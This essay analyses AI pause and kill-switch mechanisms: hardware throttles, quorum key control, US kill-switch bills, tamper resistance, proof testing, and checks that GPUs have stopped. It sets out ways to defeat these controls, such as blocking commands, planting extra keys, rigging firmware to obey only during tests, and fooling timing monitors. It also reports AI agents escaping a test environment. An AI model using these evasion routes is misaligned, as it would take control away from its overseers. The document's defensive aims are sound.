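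Software can't remove a circuit from a manufactured GPU, which favours the Princeton designs. Ma and Forzani assume an adversary who physically possesses the chip but can't alter its circuits. They don't test whether a voltage glitch, which requires no such alteration, could disturb the throttle.

An on-chip detector would keep the throttle's whole trigger path inside the chip. If an outside authority sends the command instead, an insider who controls the network connection or the machine that delivers the message can block it and keep the chip at full speed. The Princeton designs would be harder to defeat if they adopted El-Hadedy's rule that the chip stops when it receives no signal, for instance by throttling the chip whenever a regular signed message fails to arrive.

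## Who should be able to impose and lift a pause?

Even if no software can alter a circuit, whoever holds its keys can still control it. Moving a pause into hardware therefore shifts control from server administrators to the smaller group of people who sign commands, approve firmware and load keys into chips. An attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive these people too.

### The new insiders

People who can sign commands or licences can stop a chip or let it run. Firmware signers can do the same less visibly. One of them could approve a version that ignores pause orders, or that accepts one person's approval where the rules require three. Signing firmware should therefore take at least as many people as lifting a pause, or an attacker will target the firmware signers instead.

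The people who load keys into chips, a step called provisioning, are easy to overlook. A factory worker who copied the secret keys for Forzani's kill switch could later command the chips. Copying the public keys in Petrie's scheme would achieve nothing, but an insider on the design team could add a second public key and keep the matching private key. The chip would still respond to genuine commands, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the extra key.

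Organisations usually keep important signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that creates keys and signs messages without revealing the keys. Many modules erase their keys if somebody opens the case. An insider can't copy the keys, but the module will still sign whatever an authorised user sends it. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates confirming the identity of websites, kept its keys in such modules. In 2011 an intruder took over its network and used the modules to sign more than 500 fraudulent certificates.

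### Splitting a key between several people

A quorum prevents one person from misusing the key. The chip could hold five public keys and count how many of the five holders have signed an order. Or the holders could use a threshold signature, in which any *k* of *n* people can jointly produce one ordinary signature, but fewer than *k* can't.

In a toy example with a quorum of two, let the secret key be 7, and choose a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One holder gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 10, and another gets its height at *x* = 2, which is 13. Two points determine a line, so the holders could together work out the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

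The holders can sign without revealing their shares. In some schemes, a signature is the key multiplied by a number computed from the message. If the key is 7 and that number is 4, the signature is 28. Holders with shares of 10 and 13 contribute 10 × 4 = 40 and 13 × 4 = 52, which combine to give 2 × 40 − 52 = 28. Anyone could divide these contributions by 4 to recover the shares, but real schemes use a form of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication.

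A threshold signature keeps the chip simple because the chip needs only one public key, however many holders there are, but the signature often doesn't show who took part. Counting separate signatures takes more circuitry but identifies everyone who agreed, which helps an investigation after a suspicious order. If one computer generates the threshold key and hands out the shares, whoever controls it can keep the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly, so that the full key never exists in one place.

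### A quorum of three out of five

Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 5% chance of coming under an attacker's control during a year. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker controls at least three holders is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key holder. By the same kind of calculation, if each holder is reachable 90% of the time, the company would be unable to gather a quorum of three about 0.9% of the time.

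| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker controls enough holders | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three out of five people to approve is a reasonable compromise for a decision that can wait a few hours. Requiring all five would be extremely secure, but the company would often be unable to act.

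These figures hold only if key holders are compromised independently of one another, which is hard to ensure. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that an attacker gains control of every key holder at one company, perhaps by breaking into the system that manages staff laptops. If all five holders work there, the chance that the attacker gets a quorum rises from 0.12% to 2.1%. If two work there and the others work for three separate organisations, it is 0.4%. If three work there, it is 2.1% again, because three holders are a quorum. So no employer should employ more than two of the five key holders. This limit also stops any single employer from blocking a decision by refusing to sign.

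Choosing signers from separate employers doesn't protect against a government that can compel everyone in its territory, or against a criminal group that threatens several signers' families at once. Shared software can also undermine a quorum. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to approve a transfer. The thieves had altered the web software the signers used, so the signers saw an ordinary transfer but approved a different one. People who sign pause orders should check them on separate devices, preferably with software from different suppliers.

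Key holders can also become unavailable at the same time. The master key for the internet's domain name system is kept in hardware security modules, and staff normally need at least three of seven outside volunteers to attend before they can use it. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, the organisation in charge signed nine months of approvals in one session instead of the usual three months. An authority that issued chip licences nine months ahead would give up its ability to pause those chips during that period.

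### One person to stop, several to resume

Stopping is more urgent than resuming, so it makes sense to require fewer people for it. If each of the five holders has a 50% chance of answering a call within five minutes, there is a 97% chance that at least one answers but only a 50% chance that at least three do. Guillotine also requires fewer people to tighten its isolation than to loosen it, although tightening still takes more than one person.

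If any one holder can stop the system, an attacker who controls a single holder can cause an outage. In the table above, the attacker has a 22.6% chance of controlling at least one holder during the year. A disgruntled holder could also stop the model again as soon as the others restarted it.

Honest mistakes are probably tolerable. If each of the five holders wrongly pauses the model once every two years, there will be 2.5 mistaken pauses a year. If the others take two hours to lift each one, the model loses five hours a year, or about 0.06% of its running time. Malicious pauses are worse because the attacker chooses the moment. If a company uses models to defend its network, as OpenAI expects to, an attacker could pause them just before breaking in.

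To prevent one person from pausing the system repeatedly, each holder should lose the power to pause it as soon as they use it, until a quorum restores that power. Each holder can then cause only one pause before the others review what happened, and the model never restarts by itself. A holder who noticed another emergency during the review would have to ask a colleague to act. This rule is better than letting a one-person pause expire after a few hours unless a second person confirms it, because an attacker could then get a dangerous model running again by keeping the other holders out of contact until the pause expired.

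The higher threshold for resuming also makes a permanent shutdown more likely, because nobody can lift the pause if three of the five holders lose their keys. The holders need a way to replace a missing key while at least three of them can still act, and each replacement should require a quorum.

### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

The best-known controls against insiders are those on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons in Europe. The weapons wouldn't arm without the right code, so the soldiers guarding them couldn't use them on their own initiative. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. The locks are built into the weapon, much as Petrie's off-switches would be built into a chip.

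The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles a weapon or its codes. Each must know enough to recognise when the other does something improper, so a colleague who approves whatever appears on the screen wouldn't meet the standard.

A Minuteman missile launch is also easier to block than to start. It normally takes commands from crews in two separate control centres, and a crew in another centre can block it.

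These controls don't restrain the person at the top. The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the crews check only whether the order is genuine. Similarly, a quorum of engineers carrying out a government's pause orders would protect against forged orders but not foolish ones. Military planners also worried that the locks might prevent them from using the weapons when they needed to. For decades, US missile submarines had no such locks, partly because the navy feared that codes wouldn't reach the submarines in wartime.

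The comparison with AI has other limits. A warhead is supposed to stay locked for its entire life, so wrongly locking one does little harm on an ordinary day, whereas wrongly pausing a model disrupts its users immediately. Guards can also detect a missing warhead by counting, but an insider can copy a model's weights without anything going missing.

### What US lawmakers have proposed

US politicians proposed several kill-switch measures in 2026, but none had become a requirement by late November. The measures would give authority to different people, and none is known to require hardware enforcement.

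| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a pause | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | Nobody yet |
| Who would carry it out | The company | The company | Nobody yet |
| Does it require hardware? | No | No such requirement reported | No |
| Progress in 2026 | Introduced in July, not passed by late November | Fast-track attempt blocked in September | Recommendations due in November |

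#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with the Republican Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026. The bill was in committee at the end of August.

Under Lieu's draft bill of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or escaping control. They also include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

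The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable and confirm that it had done so. Officials would then check this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. These limits would protect companies from an official who acts on impulse, but the pause would be only as reliable as the company's own controls, and the order would have no effect if an AI agent had taken them over.

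The bill's requirement for an incident leaves gaps. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to the export-control directive against two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. But the draft excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment. The Anthropic case fits less well, because having dangerous abilities isn't a covered incident. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to outsiders, so it might not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

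The draft is much clearer about starting a pause than about ending one. The company must preserve the model's weights, which makes it possible to run the model again, but no rule specifies when an order should end. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for a refusal. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

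Disobeying an order could lead to a fine of up to $20 million a day, which might not deter a very large company. One that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still make money. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which may be a stronger threat.

#### The AI Emergency Button Act

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model on sale in the United States and let the company decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

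On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, objecting that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, but that seemed unlikely at the time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators in both parties expected no progress on this bill or on two other AI bills.

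#### California's executive order

Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of 18 September 2026 asked a California state agency to report by 16 November on whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective. One change would require a kill switch for frontier models, with independent organisations checking regularly that it works. The order doesn't specify who would operate the switch or what would justify using it.

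Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revives an idea Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four advisers from technology, law and public policy: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The announcement also promises consultation with technical researchers, which will matter because whether a switch is feasible is largely an engineering question.

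California has until May 2027 to publish the criteria that the independent organisations must meet, so there may be no qualified organisation to carry out the regular checks before then.

### The case for company control

The developer can usually act fastest. Its staff see the alarms, understand the system and can reach the enforcement points, whereas a government department has to learn what happened before it can give a sensible order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill-switch law immediately against a break-in.

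A company loses revenue whenever it pauses its own product, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it doesn't. It may therefore pause too late and resume too soon. The German broadcaster DW notes that even the AI Kill Switch Act would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

Thierer also objects to making a switch compulsory. He warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies merely meet the government's standard instead of competing to be safer. This could happen under the Act, since a weak software control might satisfy it. The objection is less convincing against a demanding standard, since OpenAI's own kill switch failed in September with no such law discouraging the company from doing better.

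### The case for government control

A government can weigh harms that don't appear in a company's accounts, and it can impose a pause when the company refuses. Supporters also argue that reliable pause mechanisms would help the industry by increasing public trust. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though supporting that requirement isn't the same as supporting government control of the capability.

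The main objection is that an administration could abuse the power by pausing a company's model to punish its executives, help a competitor or silence a service that criticises the government. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the catch is that the Trump administration would decide. Thierer thinks such a power is more likely to cause harm through misuse than to solve the problem.

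The Act's safeguards mostly apply after the order is issued. The Secretary must report to Congress, and a court can overturn the decision. Beforehand, the Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement. All three serve at the president's pleasure, so even if the order required a vote among them, every voter would answer to the same person.

### The case for shared control

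Sharing control would make it harder for either the company or the government to misuse the pause. Suppose two of the five keys belong to the company, one to a government agency, one to an independent safety organisation and one to the cloud provider. Any key can stop the model, but resuming takes three, so the company can't restart it without an outsider's approval. The government can stop the model once, but can't keep it off unless the holders of at least two other keys also refuse to resume.

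This arrangement has its own problems. The cloud provider earns money from the model, so it may side with the company. The agency might appoint the head of the safety organisation, or a court might order every holder to refuse. Responsibility also becomes less clear, because each holder can blame the others for a bad decision. The holders should publish their reasons after each pause, and outsiders should be able to find out who voted to resume.

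Letting any one government stop AI chips everywhere would be unacceptable, because each government could then switch off its rivals' AI. A more plausible rule would let each government stop chips in its own territory and require an international quorum to stop chips elsewhere. The quorum could take days to agree, so it would suit a planned pause in training better than an emergency.

Shared control is the most promising option for lifting a pause, where a delay of some hours is tolerable and the company has the strongest conflict of interest. The company's own staff should still be able to impose a pause, and the government should have a separate legal power to impose one if they don't act.

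### If somebody steals the switch

A national switch that could stop every major model would be an attractive target for a hostile state. NVIDIA's objection to built-in kill switches is strongest against this design, because one stolen key could disrupt thousands of organisations at once. Giving each company or data centre its own key would limit the damage.

The AI Kill Switch Act avoids a central key by relying on orders sent to companies. But the draft doesn't specify how companies should check that an order is genuine, so an attacker might succeed with a forged email. The department could sign its orders with keys kept in hardware security modules, with a quorum of officials required to approve each signature, and companies could confirm each order by telephone on a number agreed in advance.

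Stealing the keys that lift a pause is more dangerous than stealing the keys that impose one, because the thief could restart a harmful model while staff still believed it was paused. The company should keep the two sets of keys on different devices, so that one theft doesn't provide both.

### Services that depend on the model

Pausing a widely used model also stops products that other companies have built on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The revenue threshold in Lieu's bill would exclude most small developers, which answers part of Paul's objection about medical software. But a hospital's prescription checker would still stop if it relied on a large developer's paused model.

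The harm from a mistaken pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. A hospital group might use a model to check 600 prescriptions an hour, while its pharmacists can check only 200 an hour by hand. After a two-hour pause, 800 prescriptions would be waiting, which staff could clear during the day. After a week, the backlog would exceed 67,000, and the group would have had to find another system long before then.

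Lieu's draft asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to move such services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This would make people more willing to order a pause, because a false alarm would harm fewer users. But the earlier version might have the same fault, especially if the developer trained both versions similarly. A competitor's model is less likely to share the fault, but it may not have enough spare capacity if thousands of customers arrive at once. Hospitals and other essential services should therefore arrange a backup in advance and practise switching to it.

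## How can anyone tell that the mechanism will hold?

An authorised pause order won't stop the machine if a switch is stuck, if somebody has rewired the controller, or if a second power supply keeps the machine running. A drill can reveal the stuck switch but may miss the rewiring, and a particular machine may keep running even if its controller is tamper-proof. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the mechanism works when triggered, that it resists tampering, and that the machine has stopped.

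### Hidden failures and proof tests

An emergency switch is rarely used, so it can break without anybody noticing. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), distinguishes safe failures, which can trip a system needlessly, from dangerous ones, which may prevent it from acting when needed. Staff notice a needless trip because the plant stops, but a dangerous failure can stay hidden until somebody tests the switch or needs it. Engineers therefore schedule proof tests to look for hidden failures so that staff can repair them.

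Suppose the power switch on an AI server's controller develops dangerous hidden failures at a rate λ of one in a million per hour, or about one every 114 years. At *t* hours after a test, the chance that the switch has failed is about λ*t*. That chance climbs from zero just after a test to λ*T* just before the next one, where *T* is the time between tests. The average is half of the maximum:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

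A year has 8,760 hours, so a yearly test gives 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00438, or about 0.44%.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the switch fails when called |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.8% |
| 1 year | 0.44% |
| 1 month | 0.037% |
| 1 week | 0.008% |

Testing the switch monthly instead of yearly makes failure one-twelfth as likely, without any change to the switch itself. This estimate assumes that staff repair faults quickly and that λ*T*, the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests, is small.

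A pause also depends on several parts, so HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* adds the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic that makes the decision and the component that acts on it. If a detector, a controller and a power switch each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing per hour, the average chance that the pause fails when needed is about 1.3% with yearly tests and 0.11% with monthly ones.

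The calculation is suitable only for a system that people use at most once a year and at most twice per proof test. HSE wants the expected number of emergencies between tests to be far below one, so that tests find faults before an emergency occurs. If the switch breaks at a company that pauses an agent ten times a year and tests the mechanism once a year, the company will probably find out during an incident.

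The failure rate also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one in a million per hour, a manufacturer needs about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, for example from 1,000 units running for four months. Designs that exist only on paper have no operating record.

#### Tests that skip the hardest part

Many tests are incomplete. HSE lists components that a test would destroy, components that staff can't test while the plant is running, and faults that no direct test can reveal. An AI company is similarly tempted to send its controller a test order and check that it replies, but never open the power switch, because opening it would interrupt the service.

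HSE gives the example of a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and gets a full test every four years. Its average chance of failing on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find only some of the faults, reduces this to 0.015. Even constant partial testing couldn't bring it below 0.014, because the faults it can't find would remain until the next full test.

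Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give the general formula. If the frequent test finds a fraction *C* of dangerous faults and takes place every *T*<sub>1</sub> hours, and a full overhaul takes place every *T*<sub>2</sub> hours, then:

average probability of failure ≈ *C*λ*T*<sub>1</sub> / 2 + (1 − *C*)λ*T*<sub>2</sub> / 2

If a monthly drill covers 60% of the faults and staff open the power switch only at a yearly overhaul, the chance of failure with the same λ is 0.20%. Running the drill daily would barely help, because the power switch alone contributes 0.175%. Opening the switch monthly would reduce the total to 0.037%.

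#### Why the figure says nothing about an adversary

The formula assumes that failures are random and unrelated to emergencies. An attacker can violate this assumption by disabling the pause and then causing an emergency. A successful test doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can disable the pause after the test.

Suppose one emergency in ten comes from an attacker who first tries to disable the switch and succeeds half the time. With yearly tests, the switch fails in 0.44% of the other emergencies, so the overall chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.44% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.4%. Monthly tests reduce it only to about 5.0%, because nearly all the risk comes from the attacker.

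An attacker can also rig the mechanism to work only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. Altered firmware in a controller could similarly carry out a pause order in a drill but not a real one. Test orders should therefore use the same format, keys and route as real ones, and arrive without warning.

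### What a tamper-resistant case can do

O'Gara and colleagues define four terms that product descriptions often fail to distinguish. A tamper-proof device withstands every relevant attacker, given their abilities and budget. A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some of them. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has attacked it. A tamper-responding device acts when it detects an attack, for instance by deleting its keys.

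The right choice depends on whether the attacker minds getting caught. A numbered seal may deter a technician who wants to keep their job, if somebody checks it. It won't stop a government that has openly decided to break an agreement and keep its chips running.

A tamper-responding case can have a fine mesh of wires in its walls, so that drilling through them breaks or disturbs a circuit. Other designs monitor the electrical properties of the case, or fill it with radio waves and detect changes in the reflections. When the device detects tampering, it might delete the key that a GPU needs to start. In more extreme proposals, it would blow internal fuses, release acid onto the silicon or burn the chip with a thin layer of reactive metal particles. Deleting the key is compatible with a pause if someone holds a backup, but destroying the chip isn't.

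Sensors need electricity, so an attacker may wait until the device has no power. A battery can keep the sensors running. O'Gara and colleagues also describe enclosures with tiny manufacturing variations from which the device generates its key. Damage to the enclosure changes those variations, so the device can't recreate its key, even if the attack happened while the power was off.

#### What the 2024 workshop left unsolved

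Drawing on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, O'Gara and colleagues found that much of the existing work on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, run at billions of cycles a second and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Nobody has extensively tested the usual protections against tampering on such chips, and testing them may require help from the companies that design the chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that El-Hadedy used for the job-approval gate.

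A sealed case also makes repairs harder, and false alarms become a serious problem in a large cluster. If each of 10,000 cases gives one false alarm every 50 years, the cluster will have 200 a year, or about four a week. If each alarm deletes a key, staff will have to keep restoring chips, and some will want to switch the sensors off.

The tools for attacking chips are also becoming cheaper, including electron microscopes that reveal a circuit's layout and ion beams that can edit it. Smaller, more complicated circuits make it harder for an attacker to find a target, but also harder for an inspector to find a malicious circuit. A secure chip can still have vulnerable connections to the parts around it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making components check each other's identity and work only in approved combinations.

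#### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for devices and software that handle cryptographic keys. It has four levels, which differ considerably in physical protection:

| Level | Main physical protection for a hardware device |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case that erases the keys if somebody opens a cover |
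| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that erase the keys on any intrusion, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

NIST, the US standards institute that runs the scheme, takes the detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving certificates issued under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. A company buying a new device to hold its pause keys should therefore ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

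Level 3 or 4 makes sense for that device, since anyone who copies the keys can lift a pause. But the certificate covers only the device, not the wire from the controller to the power switch or the people who may request a signature. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the top two levels for AI hardware, with requirements that cover high-performance chips and leaks through power use or timing.

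### Checking the design and cutting chips open

Inspectors can look for some weaknesses before a chip goes on sale. For the embedded off-switch, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several security blocks control every path for calculations and data. The audit would catch an unguarded path that optimised software might otherwise find. Inspectors would then remove the layers of randomly sampled finished chips and photograph the circuits to check for unauthorised changes.

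The two checks catch different insiders. If a factory worker alters the circuit, the photographs won't match the approved layout. If a member of the design team adds a second public key before approval, the photographs will still match, so only the design audit can catch it.

The required sample depends on how many chips the attacker has altered. If a fraction *f* of a large batch is altered, a random sample of *n* chips misses them all with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose 10,000 chips in a million are altered, the scale that the embedded off-switch is meant to prevent. Destroying about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a thief might need only 20 chips to run a stolen model. Finding one of those with the same confidence would require destroying about 139,000 chips.

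Sampling therefore defends well against large-scale sabotage at the factory but poorly against the alteration of a few chips. It also depends on inspectors recognising the alterations. Because owners can alter chips after delivery, some samples should come from data centres.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining shows what can happen when many owners have a financial reason to break a lock on their graphics cards. In February 2021 the company launched a card that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, in order to keep gaming cards available for gamers. Miners could earn more if they removed the limit.

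Within a month, NVIDIA mistakenly released a driver that lifted the limit. The company revised the lock and extended it to more cards that May. By August, independent mining software had reached about 70% of full speed on them, and by May 2022 other programs had reached full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the original purpose of the limit.

It took about three months to partially bypass the lock on the later cards and a year to bypass it completely. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in service for about three years, so a similar lock would be useless for most of the chip's life. They suggest fixing known flaws in each new generation and varying the designs, so that one successful attack affects fewer chips.

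The comparison is more worrying for selective controls than for a complete halt. NVIDIA's limiter had to detect mining while leaving games at full speed, so programmers could look for ways to mine without triggering it. A switch that cuts all power doesn't have to distinguish between workloads. The record still shows that a vendor's confidence at launch is weak evidence, and that a control needs testing by people who gain from breaking it.

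### Confirming that a machine has stopped

A pause is easiest to confirm when the power is off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, proposes controls that include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and power and network meters outside the chips. If these can't establish what a chip is doing, the operator switches it off, and the monitors keep checking that it stays off.

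*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) likewise treats disconnection as a last resort for governments that don't trust chip monitoring, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware has no power. But disconnected chips can't do permitted work either. Barnett adds that mere suspicion that someone has subverted the monitoring could undermine an agreement.

#### Power readings and inspections

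A power meter works well on a rack that should be completely off, because any sustained current needs an explanation. It is less reliable on a rack that should be idle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load and roughly a tenth of that when idle. In a rack of 32, one busy GPU would add about 630 watts to the 2,200 that the idle GPUs draw together. A meter with a 40-kilowatt range and an error of 1% of that range could be wrong by 400 watts, and changes in fan speed could hide much of the remaining 230. A GPU working slowly would be even harder to detect.

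The company can reduce the error by putting a meter on each server's supply. The meters, like the controller, should have their own administrators. An inspector must also look for anything that bypasses the meters, such as a battery, a second power cable or a mobile modem.

Power and network readings together are more informative than either alone, because a machine that sends very little data could still be doing a lot of work. These checks cover only machines that the inspectors know about, so an idle rack is no evidence that a copy of the model isn't running elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's effort to catalogue large data centres, which located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

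#### Inferring GPU use from timing and memory

If staff want to examine a frozen model, they have to leave the power on, so they need another way to tell whether the GPUs are running anything. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a method that doesn't rely on the GPU's own usage reports. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response. If the GPU is also running a language model, the puzzle should take longer.

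They built four kinds of test:

- **Hash search:** the GPU tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a set value.
- **Sequential calculation:** the GPU squares large numbers repeatedly, and each step needs the previous result.
- **Matrix multiplication:** the GPU uses its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of a language model's arithmetic.
- **Memory test:** the GPU stores a large block of random data, then has to read from it when a question arrives at a random moment.

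The first two tests ran on a T4, a small NVIDIA GPU, and the other two on an H100. In the first three, language models running at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

The memory test used 60 gigabytes of data on the H100. The answer came quickly if the data stayed in the GPU's own memory, but more slowly if it was in the server's ordinary memory, because every read then had to cross a slower connection. Across 550 measurements, the difference exceeded 350 milliseconds. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters, it left too little room for the test data, so some of the data spilled into ordinary memory and the answer came late.

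The laboratory result is clear, but Monfared and colleagues haven't set formal thresholds or measured how often the tests would wrongly report a GPU as busy or idle. They describe the results as statistical signals that lack the certainty of a cryptographic proof.

Hash searches depend on luck, so their times vary widely. The average time of *n* searches has a typical relative error of 1/√*n*, so reliably detecting a 20% slowdown takes about 225 searches. Sequential calculations have much steadier times and need fewer repeats.

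The memory test shows that the data is in place, but not that the GPU is idle. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory would still have 20 left, enough for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. Running the matrix test as well could reveal that model, unless the server suspended the model whenever a puzzle arrived. Sending puzzles continuously would leave less opportunity for this, but it uses a lot of power and slows permitted work.

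A different GPU could also solve the puzzles in place of the one under test. Monfared and colleagues use small differences in rounding to identify the model of GPU, but two H100s give the same result. They accept this because they want to know whether the right kind of hardware did the work. This is a serious gap for a pause, because a spare H100 could solve the puzzles while the suspect one kept running its workload. To rule this out, an inspector would need to check the wiring or test every GPU at the same time.

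These tests are a useful supplement when the power has to stay on. Once staff have collected the evidence they need, cutting the power gives a much clearer answer.

### A test plan for one rack

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to test a rack of four servers with eight GPUs each. A separate controller can disconnect the rack's network cables and both of its power supplies. Each power supply passes through two switches, either of which can cut it. After a stop order, the controller cuts the network immediately and the power ten minutes later, which gives staff time to copy the memory. If the controller loses the heartbeat signal from the control console for 60 seconds, it cuts both the network and the power. Resuming requires three of the five key holders.

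This plan and its limits are illustrative. Before each test, the company moves the rack's users to other machines and gives the agent harmless work. People who don't administer the rack or the controller choose the time and read separate meters. The first three tests take place every month, and the rest take place once a year and after any change to the controller.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
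| Send a genuine stop order without warning | No network traffic after 5 seconds, and no current after 10 minutes and 5 seconds | Any later traffic or current |
| Unplug the control console | Network and power both off within 65 seconds | Either stays on |
| Open each power switch separately, with its partner held closed | Every switch cuts its supply | Any switch doesn't |
| Restore the mains supply during a pause, then try to resume with two keys and with three | The rack stays off until three holders approve | It restarts early, or refuses three valid approvals |
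| Send 1,000 forged, altered or repeated resume orders | The controller rejects them all | It accepts one |
| Give outside testers full control of the servers for two weeks | They can't block, delay or reverse a pause | They succeed once, by any route |
| Open the case of a spare controller, with its power on and then off | The keys become unusable both times | Anyone can still sign with them |
| Inspect the paused rack | Seals intact, no unlisted equipment, no current on a portable meter | Any unexplained difference |
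| Resume a saved job | It continues from the saved point with correct results | Staff can't recover the work |

The company has to test the power switches separately because a test that opens both would succeed even if one had stuck. The outside testers should include people with physical access to the rack, and could also use an AI agent. The company shouldn't train a model on the results, since that would reward the model for finding ways round the pause.

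Even if a mechanism passes these tests for a year, with 12 successful stop orders in a row, its true chance of failure could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 680 consecutive successes to show that the chance is below 0.44%. A company with 60 identical racks could collect 720 results in a year, provided that it counted every failure. Even then, the figure would apply only to random faults.

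If any test fails, the rack should stay off until staff have repaired the fault and repeated the whole test plan. They should also review what the agents have done since the last successful test, because the pause may have been broken that whole time.
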